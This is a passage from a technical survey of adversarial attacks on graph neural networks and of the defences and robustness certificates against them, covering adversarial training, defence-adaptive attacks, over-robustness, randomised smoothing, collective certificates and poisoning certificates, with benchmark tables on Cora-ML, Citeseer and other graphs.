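Adversarial training deals with wrong predictions directly. It looks for weights θ that do well on the worst graph the attacker could produce:

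minimise over θ: max over allowed graphs Ĝ of training loss( θ, Ĝ )

Adversarial training searches at each step for a change to the graph that raises the loss, then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered graph. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this is harder with graphs than with separate images, because a change at one node spreads to others. The search is also limited by the quality of the attack it uses, and it has to run many times during training.

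Adversarial training has had mixed results so far. Foth and colleagues found that it helped a graph transformer far more than a GCN. In the Citeseer test above, FLAG limited the damage from JANUS better than GNNGuard did, perhaps because FLAG doesn't depend on fake nodes looking unusual. On Products, GNNGuard did better, and JANUS fooled the FLAG model on nearly every node. If an attacker has poisoned the graph before training, adversarial training protects predictions that may already be wrong.

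### Attacks designed for each defence

Researchers often test a new defence only with attacks planned on an ordinary GCN, which measures how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, its weights and the defence. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven that covered the main approaches. They also tuned each defence to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on the original graph.

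Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted their attack to each defence. Against a similarity filter such as Jaccard-GCN, the attacker can consider only links that the filter would keep, and a first working attack took about half an hour to develop. SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation built from its main patterns, took three days. Ordinary attacks waste changes on links that this approximation removes, so the researchers estimated how well each possible link would survive and favoured those that would. Many of the links they added went to nodes of high degree. Changing 2% of the links on Cora-ML reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

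Each defence's robustness score was its accuracy over a range of attack budgets. For attacks on the whole test set, the score included only accuracy above that of a model that ignores the links. On average, scores were 40% lower under the adapted attacks than under the standard ones. Nearly half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. A soft-median model and GRAND, which trains on copies of the data with random features blanked out, kept an advantage in some settings.

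These attacks edited links and did not inject nodes. Deleting links was especially effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft-median model, probably because a defence that discounts bad links can't restore links that have been deleted. An attacker who can only add nodes can't delete links, so the results may understate how well these defences work against injection.

Hou and colleagues also aimed their attacks directly at each defended model. The table shows the percentage of Cora-ML targets that each model still classified correctly. The budget is the number of links the attacker may change, as a share of the target's degree.

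| Model | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the links | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

RUNG is by far the most robust of the models that use links. But once the attacker can change half as many links as the target has, RUNG does no better than the model that ignores links. The differences between these two models under attack are smaller than the variation between runs, which was 5 to 10 points. RUNG loses little more than the benefit of the links, while a GCN becomes almost always wrong. Hou and colleagues found that attacks on RUNG concentrated on links between similar nodes, so the attacker again had to use disguise.

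GNNGuard did much better in a large re-test, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), which covered seven attacks and eight defences in more than 453,000 experiments. The targets included the nodes with the most and the fewest links. When the attacker could change one link on Cora, the six established attacks fooled a GCN on 26% to 32% of targets and GNNGuard on 7% to 8%. GNNGuard was the best defence across Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed.

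The results differ mainly because of what the attacker knows. Ngo and colleagues planned most attacks on a surrogate model and did not study attacks tailored to each defence's mechanism. They aimed one general attack directly at the defended models, but this made only a marginal difference. GNNGuard therefore seems useful against an attacker who doesn't know it is there, but the tests by Hou and colleagues suggest it offers little protection against one who does.

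In the same study, some sophisticated attacks achieved little against defended models. A simple baseline that picks links using only degrees and features was the most damaging attack in 19 of 45 defended evasion settings. Even without a defence, attacks on high-degree nodes succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time.

Papers on defences published in late 2026 give more attention to attacks adapted to the defence. *GPromptShield* (2026) argues that any defence that relies on a single warning sign, such as low similarity, fails once the attacker avoids producing that sign. *RGDM* (2026) trains a model on additional synthetic graph structures and includes a test in which the attacker knows this and alters the final training graph. With 25% of links changed, RGDM still improved an existing defence on every dataset tested. The test covers only one kind of attack at one budget, and only a certificate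 could rule out a stronger attack.

### When a change should alter the answer

GNNGuard achieved a perfect score in one of the tests by Ngo and colleagues because it had deleted every link in the graph. The test used Chameleon, a graph in which linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. No attack changed any prediction, but with no links left, GNNGuard would also have ignored changes to the links that should have changed the answer.

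In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), Gosch, Sturm and colleagues object that robustness tests usually treat every changed prediction as an error. People can't easily check whether a paper still belongs to the same topic after several of its citations change, whereas they can see that a slightly altered photograph still shows a cat. Since most nodes have few links, even a few changes may replace most of a node's neighbourhood. Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps its old answer after the right answer has changed.

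To measure this, they generated graphs in which they could calculate the right answer. A coin flip decides each node's class, and the node's features come from a bell curve centred on a different point for each class. Two nodes link with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't. With 1,000 nodes, this gives about as many links per node as in Cora. Because these rules are known, the more likely class of any node can be calculated from its features and links. A classifier that always picks that class is called Bayes optimal, and no other can be more accurate on average.

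Suppose an account has uninformative features and links to three genuine accounts and one fraudulent account. A link within a class is 4.2 times as likely as one between classes, so each linked genuine account multiplies the odds that the account is genuine by 4.2, and each linked fraudulent account divides them by 4.2. The odds are therefore about 18 to 1 in favour of "genuine". Missing links are also evidence, but their effects almost cancel out. If an attacker adds links to three more fraudulent accounts, the odds become 4.2 to 1 in favour of "fraudulent". A standard test would still count "genuine" as the correct prediction, although it is now probably wrong.

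In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch and colleagues found that for most nodes, commonly used budgets allow many changes that alter the right answer. Every graph neural network they tested was over-robust, meaning that it kept some predictions after the right answer had changed. They measure over-robustness as the share of a model's apparent robustness that lies beyond that point. If predictions withstand five changes on average but the right answer changes after four, the score is 0.2. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, reduced over-robustness without lowering accuracy or making the models easier to fool. By this standard, some of the flips at the larger budgets in the Cora-ML table may have been reasonable responses to the new links.

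They also proved a theorem about classifying a node that has just joined a fully labelled graph. Training aims to minimise:

ordinary error + λ · ( λ₁ · adversarial error + λ₂ · over-robust error )

Adversarial error is the chance that an attacker can change the model's prediction without changing the right answer. Over-robust error is the chance that an attacker can change the right answer while the prediction stays the same. If the Bayes optimal classifier defines the right answer and is among the models that training could produce, then every model that minimises the sum of these two errors is Bayes optimal.

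The proof works because a Bayes optimal classifier that matches the reference changes its prediction exactly when the right answer changes. Both robustness errors are then zero, and the ordinary error is as low as it can be. Any other model with the same total error must also have the lowest possible ordinary error. A model can therefore be robust without losing accuracy on a new node. Mujkanovic and colleagues saw a similar pattern in practice, as defences that were more accurate before an attack were also more robust. But the theorem doesn't show that a GCN can represent the best classifier or that training would find it. It also covers only the new node's label, not the labels of the nodes it links to.

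The objection is weaker when the links are fake. In the synthetic graphs, a node's links are evidence about its class because the same random process produces both. But three fraudsters who befriend a genuine account don't make its owner a fraudster, so a model should discount their links. Three new citations from real papers, however, may be good evidence that an older paper belongs to a different topic. A similarity filter would treat both cases the same way if the features and links were the same.

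## Guarantees on how many predictions an attack can change

A defence that has stopped every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate proves that no attack within a stated budget, known or new, can change a prediction. The exact verifiers described earlier become too slow when receptive fields are large. Other certificates avoid exact verification by turning the prediction into a vote and limiting how many votes an attacker can affect.

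Suppose a model classifies an account in 100 versions of the graph, and each result counts as one vote. "Genuine" gets 60 votes, "fraudulent" gets 30 and a third class gets 10. If an attacker can affect at most ten versions, the worst outcome is that ten votes move from "genuine" to "fraudulent", and "genuine" still wins by 50 to 40. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on foreseeing whether the effects of a new node cancel, reverse or combine. It is pessimistic because the proof counts every message that reaches a node as flipping its prediction, although most don't.

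### Voting over random copies

Randomised smoothing produces the votes by making many copies of the graph, deleting parts of each at random and running the same model on all of them. The smoothed prediction is the class with the most votes. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) deletes each link with probability p_d and masks each node with probability p_a, replacing all its features with a fixed list of numbers. The attacker in the paper changes the features of a few existing nodes after training. In any copy where no message from those nodes reaches the target, the attack does not change the model's vote.

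Suppose the altered account is two hops from the target, with only one path between them, and each link has a 0.7 chance of being deleted. The message arrives only if both links survive:

(1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.09

The attacker can therefore affect at most 9% of the copies. At worst, all of them move from the leading class to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the leader is more than 18 percentage points ahead. A second two-hop path that shares no link with the first raises the chance of arrival to 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, and the required lead to 34 points. In general, the prediction is safe if:

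share of leading class − Δ > share of runner-up + Δ

Δ is the probability that at least one message from the altered nodes arrives. For a single altered node, Scholten and colleagues prove that:

Δ ≤ (1 − p_a) · [ 1 − Π ( 1 − (1 − p_d)^length ) ]

The product covers every path from the altered node to the target that visits no node twice and has no more links than the model has layers. In one of the paper's tests on Cora-ML, p_d was 0.31 and p_a was 0.794. At those values, if there is only one path, a message from a direct neighbour reaches the target in 14% of copies, and a message from a node two hops away reaches it in 10%. As with the influence scores, the effect on the target is smaller when the altered node is farther away.

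Once Δ reaches one half, no lead is large enough to guarantee the prediction, even if every copy votes the same way. At these settings, the guarantee therefore covers at most four altered neighbours, or six altered nodes at two hops, if each has only one path to the target.

An attention model smoothed in this way was about 79% accurate on Cora-ML. It used each target's own features unmasked, so the guarantee didn't cover an attack on the target itself. In a comparison on Cora-ML, Scholten and colleagues' method used 2,000 copies and took 17 seconds, while an earlier smoothing method used a million copies and took up to 25 minutes. Because the program examines only a sample of the possible copies, each guarantee has up to a 1% chance of being wrong.

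Removing links beforehand strengthens the guarantee because it leaves fewer paths for messages. Scholten and colleagues removed about 8% of the links in Cora-ML and could certify noticeably more predictions against attacks from two hops away, with accuracy still at 80%. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't influence which links the operator removes.

The method only partly covers injected nodes. Masking doesn't help, because even a blank profile can change predictions. Deleting links helps, but the operator must know where the new node is attached to calculate Δ. An attacker who can add links freely could raise Δ as far as necessary.

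### Copies in which the injected nodes have no links

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, avoid having to know where the new nodes attach. They limit the attacker to ρ injected nodes with at most τ links each, and calculate the probability that every fake link disappears from a copy. Each copy loses nodes as well as links at random. Deleting a node removes all its links, so a single deletion can disconnect an injected node completely. A fake link also disappears if the node at its other end is deleted. The probability that they all disappear is at least:

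P = [ p_n + (1 − p_n) · (p_e + p_n − p_e·p_n)^τ ]^ρ

Here p_n is the chance of deleting a node and p_e is the chance of deleting a link. The bracket covers the two ways an injected node can be disconnected. Either the node is deleted, or it survives and each of its links is deleted separately.

With p_n at 0.9 and p_e at 0.8, ten injected nodes with five links each lose all 50 links in about 91% of copies. If the program deleted only links, at the same rate of 0.8, the probability would be 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000.

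The copies that lose every fake link vote as they would have without the attack. In the worst case, all the others vote for the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if:

P × lead > 1 − P

The lead is the leading class's share of the vote minus the runner-up's, both measured without the attack. In the example, a lead of just over 10 points is enough. No lead can exceed 100 points, so P must be above one half, which limits the guarantee to 71 injected nodes at these settings.

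The table gives results for evasion attacks. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes whose predictions are correct and guaranteed not to change.

| | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN, no attack | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| Smoothed GCN, no attack | 73.5% | 67.4% |
| Certified, 10 nodes with 5 links each | 72.9% | 66.6% |
| Certified, 10 nodes with 10 links each | 72.1% | 66.6% |

The guarantee costs about 8 points of ordinary accuracy on Cora-ML and 3 on Citeseer, and requires running the model on 100,000 copies.

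These numbers are less impressive than they look. Injected nodes can't affect a model that ignores links, as long as its weights stay fixed, and heavy smoothing comes close to producing such a model. With p_n at 0.9 and p_e at 0.8, an account with ten friends has no links in 98% of the copies. In all of those copies, the model uses only the account's own features and gives the same answer, so that answer wins the vote and the account's friends have almost no effect on it.

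Lai and colleagues acknowledge the comparison with a model that ignores links, and report only settings in which the smoothed model was more accurate. The links must therefore still have helped, presumably during training. But much of the protection comes from discarding the information that an attacker could corrupt.

### One attack for all predictions

Certifying each prediction separately and counting the successes gives a guarantee for the whole graph, but the count is too low because this method assumes the attacker can use a different altered graph against each prediction. Schuchardt and colleagues improve the count by requiring a single altered graph and by ignoring changes outside a prediction's receptive field.

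Suppose ten accounts have receptive fields that don't overlap, and a certificate guarantees each prediction against two changed features in its receptive field, but not three. An attacker can change six features in total. Checked separately, none of the predictions is guaranteed, because all six changes could fall in any one receptive field. But flipping a prediction takes at least three changes in its own receptive field, so the attacker can flip at most two. At least eight predictions are therefore guaranteed to stay the same, though we can't know in advance which ones.

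When receptive fields overlap, one change can count against several predictions, so finding the attacker's best plan becomes an optimisation problem:

minimise (number of targets) − Σ t_n

subject to Σ b_m ≥ p_n · t_n for each target n, summing over the nodes m in its receptive field

and Σ b_m ≤ r, summing over all nodes

b_m is the number of features changed at node m, and r is the total budget. p_n is the smallest number of changes for which the separate certificate for n fails. t_n is 1 if the attacker might flip prediction n and 0 otherwise. The minimum is the number of predictions guaranteed to survive any single attack.

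Solving this exactly takes too long on large graphs, so Schuchardt and colleagues let the variables take fractional values, as mixed-integer solvers do in their first step. A prediction can then count as half lost, which may make the answer too low but never too high.

For a smoothed GCN on Citeseer, the average certifiable budget rose from about 7 deleted features to 352. With a different certificate for the separate predictions, the average for added features rose from 17 to 971. These averages cover changes anywhere in the graph and include large budgets at which only some predictions are safe, so they don't mean that a typical prediction withstands 352 changes to its own neighbourhood.

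The calculation doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy any further than smoothing already has. Once the separate certificates were ready, it took 0.3 seconds on Citeseer, 2 seconds on Cora and nearly 6 minutes on Pubmed. It can also include limits that the separate certificates lack. On Cora-ML, where the attacker could delete up to 1,000 links in total, the share of safe predictions more than doubled when deletions were also limited to one per node.

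Models without a hop limit need a different approach, because every prediction depends on the whole input. Many of these predictions still depend mainly on one region. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) therefore smooths each prediction with its own pattern of noise, adding less noise in the region that matters most to that prediction and more elsewhere. An attacker has to make a larger change in the noisier regions to have the same effect, and so must again choose which predictions to target. On image segmentation and node classification, this smoothing gave both higher accuracy and stronger guarantees than existing methods.

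The original calculation by Schuchardt and colleagues doesn't help against an attacker who can add links. Added links can bring any node into a target's receptive field, so the attacker no longer has to divide the budget between regions.

### A collective guarantee against injected nodes

An injected node with four links can attach to any nodes in the graph, but to no more than four of them. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this limit to extend collective certificates to injected nodes in evasion attacks. The solver chooses all the injected nodes' links, up to τ per node, to put as many predictions as possible at risk.

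They smooth the model by deleting both nodes and links, as in the 2023 method. For a two-layer model, a prediction is at risk if:

1 − (1 − s)^(N₁) · (1 − s²)^(N₂) ≥ lead / 2

The left side is an upper limit on the probability that a message from any injected node reaches the target. N₁ is the number of fake links to the target, and N₂ is the number of two-step paths from injected nodes to the target. The value s is (1 − p_e)(1 − p_n), taken here as the chance that a message survives one step.

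With p_e at 0.9 and p_n at 0.8, s is 0.02. If every copy votes for the same class, the attacker needs 35 direct links to put the prediction at risk, because 1 − 0.98³⁵ is just over one half. With 140 injected nodes and four links each, the attacker has 560 links, enough for 16 such targets. Two-step paths add only a little reach, because each delivers a message in at most 0.04% of copies.

The next table shows the results at these settings on a version of Citeseer with 2,110 nodes. The targets were 100 nodes that the model had classified correctly, and each injected node had at most four links.

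| Injected nodes | 20 | 50 | 100 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified separately | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Certified collectively | 97.0% | 93.0% | 86.2% | 81.2% |

The result for 140 nodes is close to the 84% estimated from the count of direct links. The separate certificate fails for every target at once because it depends on the chance that all fake links in the graph disappear. At these settings, that chance drops below one half at 45 injected nodes. The collective certificate is slightly weaker for small attacks because the solver may use fractional links. In tests with up to 12 injected nodes, this lowered the certified share by about 5%. An operator can calculate both certificates from the same copies and use whichever is better.

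The solver took about a minute for 140 injected nodes, in addition to the time needed to run the model on 100,000 copies. The percentages don't include nodes that the model already got wrong, so certified accuracy over all test nodes would be lower. The smoothed model also uses links as little as before, since at these settings an account with ten friends has no links in 96% of copies.

The proof also has a small gap for the two-layer GCN, one of the two models that Lai and colleagues tested. It counts paths of at most two links, but the GCN's degree weights carry a change one link further. This leaves out a probability of about eight in a million for each three-link path at these settings. The proof has no such gap for the other model, which uses attention.

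### Splitting the graph into parts

Random copies leave a small chance that a guarantee is wrong. Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, remove it by splitting the graph into fixed parts with a hash function, a rule that scatters nodes or links in an apparently random way but always gives the same result. The model classifies the target once in each part, and the most common answer wins. If the leading class has c₁ votes and the runner-up has c₂, the prediction can withstand this many changed parts:

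M = ⌊ (c₁ − c₂ − tie) / 2 ⌋

The half brackets mean rounding down, and "tie" is 1 if a tied vote goes to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Each changed part can move one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the vote is 60 to 30, 15 changed parts would at worst tie it at 45 each. The prediction therefore withstands 15 changed parts if the leader wins ties, and 14 if the runner-up does.

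How many parts an injected node can change depends on how the operator splits the graph. The simpler method keeps every node in every part but puts each link in only one part. A fake account with five links can then change at most five parts, because it has no links in the others and so sends no messages there. But a fake account with 16 links could overturn the vote of 60 to 30 by itself.

Li and Wang's second method removes this weakness. It treats each link as a pair of one-way links and assigns them to parts by their sender:

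1. The hash function gives each node the number of one part.
2. All the links along which that node sends messages go into that part.
3. In every other part, the node can receive messages but can't send any.

An injected node can then change only one vote on any existing node, however many links it has. The 60-to-30 vote withstands 15 injected nodes even if each one links to every node in the network. This requires a model whose weights don't depend on how many nodes a sender sends to, such as one that takes a mean. Assigning whole nodes to separate parts would be simpler, but each target would appear in only one part and get only one vote.

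The guarantee covers evasion attacks by an attacker who knows everything about the model and can combine injected nodes, changed links and rewritten features. With either split, Li and Wang certified about 70% accuracy on node classification against 200 changes. Under the first split, each link of an injected node counts as one change, while under the second the whole node counts as one. Accuracy without an attack can't be lower than certified accuracy, so it was at least about 70%. The model has to run once on each part. Li and Wang applied the method to a shopping graph with 2 million nodes and 51 million links.

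Splitting has the same drawback as heavy smoothing. To withstand 200 changed parts, a prediction needs a lead of at least 400 votes, which requires at least 400 parts. An account with ten friends receives messages from them in at most ten of those parts. In the remaining 390 or more, the model can use only the account's own features, and those parts decide the vote.

### Guarantees for a retrained model

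When an attacker changes the graph before training, a vote protects the prediction only if each part has a separate model, trained on that part alone. A change to one part then does not affect the other models, so the same vote count applies.

This approach came from image classification, where training data are plentiful. The CIFAR-10 collection has 50,000 training images, so dividing it into 1,000 parts still leaves 50 images in each. The resulting vote was guaranteed to classify 50% of test images correctly even with up to 392 false training labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the approach fails on ordinary graphs because they have too few labels and links to divide among the parts.

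The version of Cora-ML used here has 843 training labels. Dividing them among 80 parts leaves each part about ten labels to cover seven classes, and accuracy fell from 78.8% to about 40%. The graph's 7,981 links become scarce even faster when divided. With 800 parts, each has about ten links for 2,810 nodes. With more than about 30 parts, the vote was less accurate than a model that ignored links.

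Using fewer parts would limit the guarantee, because the number of changes a vote can withstand is never more than half the number of parts. Gosch and colleagues instead fill in the missing labels and links separately within each part. To protect against false labels, they divide the labels and keep all the links in every part. They then spread the few labels in each part along the links:

S_new = α · Ã · S + (1 − α) · Y

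S gives each node a score for every class, and Y holds the labels in that part. Ã is the adjacency matrix with degree weights, and α, set to 0.9, controls how much a node's score depends on its neighbours. After repeating this step up to 100 times, the program labels the 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class. It trains a GCN on the enlarged set of labels, adds that model's 50 most confident predictions for each class and trains again. Spreading the labels first works better because ten labels are too few to train a good GCN.

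To protect against changed links, the method divides the links into parts and keeps all the labels. In each part, it trains a first model, links pairs of nodes that this model confidently puts in the same class, and trains a second model on the resulting graph. There can be up to 20 added links for every link in the original graph.

The guarantee still holds because each part's extra labels and links depend only on that part's data. A false label may cause the program to add more false labels, but only within the same part.

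The repair typically raised accuracy in the absence of an attack to between 70% and 80%. In tests with three kinds of model, this accuracy was around 80% with divided labels, 76% with divided links and 67% with both. With 80 parts, no vote can withstand more than 40 false labels, and with 800 parts, none can withstand more than 400 changed links. Even below these limits, the certified share of predictions falls steadily as the attack budget grows.

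On a two-class version of Cora-ML, certified accuracy was 66.5% with 5% of the labels flipped and 36.2% with 10%. An exact certificate for infinitely wide networks reached 68.7% and 32.6%, respectively, but it handles only small sets of labels. The result at 5% varied by about 18 points between runs, so the 2.2-point difference at that level means little.

For changed links, a model that ignores links is a stricter baseline, because its predictions stay the same however many links are changed, even before training. It was 74.0% accurate on Cora-ML and 73.1% on Pubmed, compared with 78.8% and 83.7% for an ordinary GCN. A link certificate is therefore useful only while certified accuracy stays in the narrow range between the two models' accuracies. On Citeseer, the model that ignores links was more accurate than the GCN, at 70.4% against 67.5%.

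Gosch and colleagues' method beat the model without links up to a certain budget. Gosch and colleagues also re-tested PGNNCert, an earlier poisoning certificate that splits the graph by links or by nodes, as AGNNCert does. When PGNNCert split the graph into 60 parts, it was less accurate than the model without links on every graph they tried.

Protection against false labels and changed links together is still weak on small graphs. These graphs can be split into only about ten parts, which leaves almost no guarantee against even one change. The method also relies on linked nodes being alike. In tests on artificial graphs, it helped only when at least 60% of links joined nodes of the same class.

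Training for the label certificate on Cora-ML took 6.4 seconds per part, or about nine minutes for 80 parts. Training for the link certificate took 1.9 seconds per part when the program added as many links as the original graph had, or about 25 minutes for 800 parts. Training takes longer if the program adds more links, and the link certificate doesn't scale to graphs as large as Arxiv, although the label certificate does.

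Gosch and colleagues also attacked a vote over 800 parts, using links designed to attack an ordinary GCN, and the vote's accuracy hardly changed. Nobody has yet designed an attack for this kind of vote, so it isn't clear how much damage a better attacker could do beyond the certified budget.

Their budget counts changed links and false labels, not new nodes. A new node and its features would be present in every part, even where the node had no links. The program could then use it as one end of an added link in any part, so one injected node might change many votes.

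The 2023 smoothing method does cover injected nodes in poisoning attacks. Lai and colleagues trained a separate GCN on each of 1,000 random copies and left nodes without links out of the training. In a copy where every fake link has disappeared, the injected nodes play no part, and training produces the same model as before the attack. The table shows their best results over several smoothing settings, for injected nodes with at most five links each:

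| Graph | Copies that vote on a node | No attack | Certified, 3 nodes | Certified, 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | All | 77.0% | 48.0% | 35.1% |
| Cora-ML | Only those where it has a link | 81.9% | 66.6% | 55.4% |
| Citeseer | All | 73.4% | 49.3% | 32.1% |
| Citeseer | Only those where it has a link | 71.7% | 53.0% | 42.8% |

Leaving out copies where the target has no links improves the guarantee and ensures that the vote uses the target's neighbours. It also requires assuming that the attacker gives no node more new links than it already had, and it leaves fewer copies to vote. With p_n at 0.9 and p_e at 0.1, only about 60 of the 1,000 copies vote on an account with ten friends. At that setting, the smoothed model was 78.4% accurate on Cora-ML without an attack, about 3 points below an ordinary GCN, and had a certified accuracy of 53.3% against ten injected nodes.

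Lai and colleagues also tested their smoothed models against the disguised injection attack that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022. With 50 injected nodes, an ordinary GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell from 81.6% to 76.4%. The accuracy of a smoothed model that deleted fewer nodes, with p_n at 0.7, fell only from 81.4% to 80.8%. This model was the most accurate under that attack, but at this setting the certificate could not guarantee any of its predictions against even ten injected nodes.
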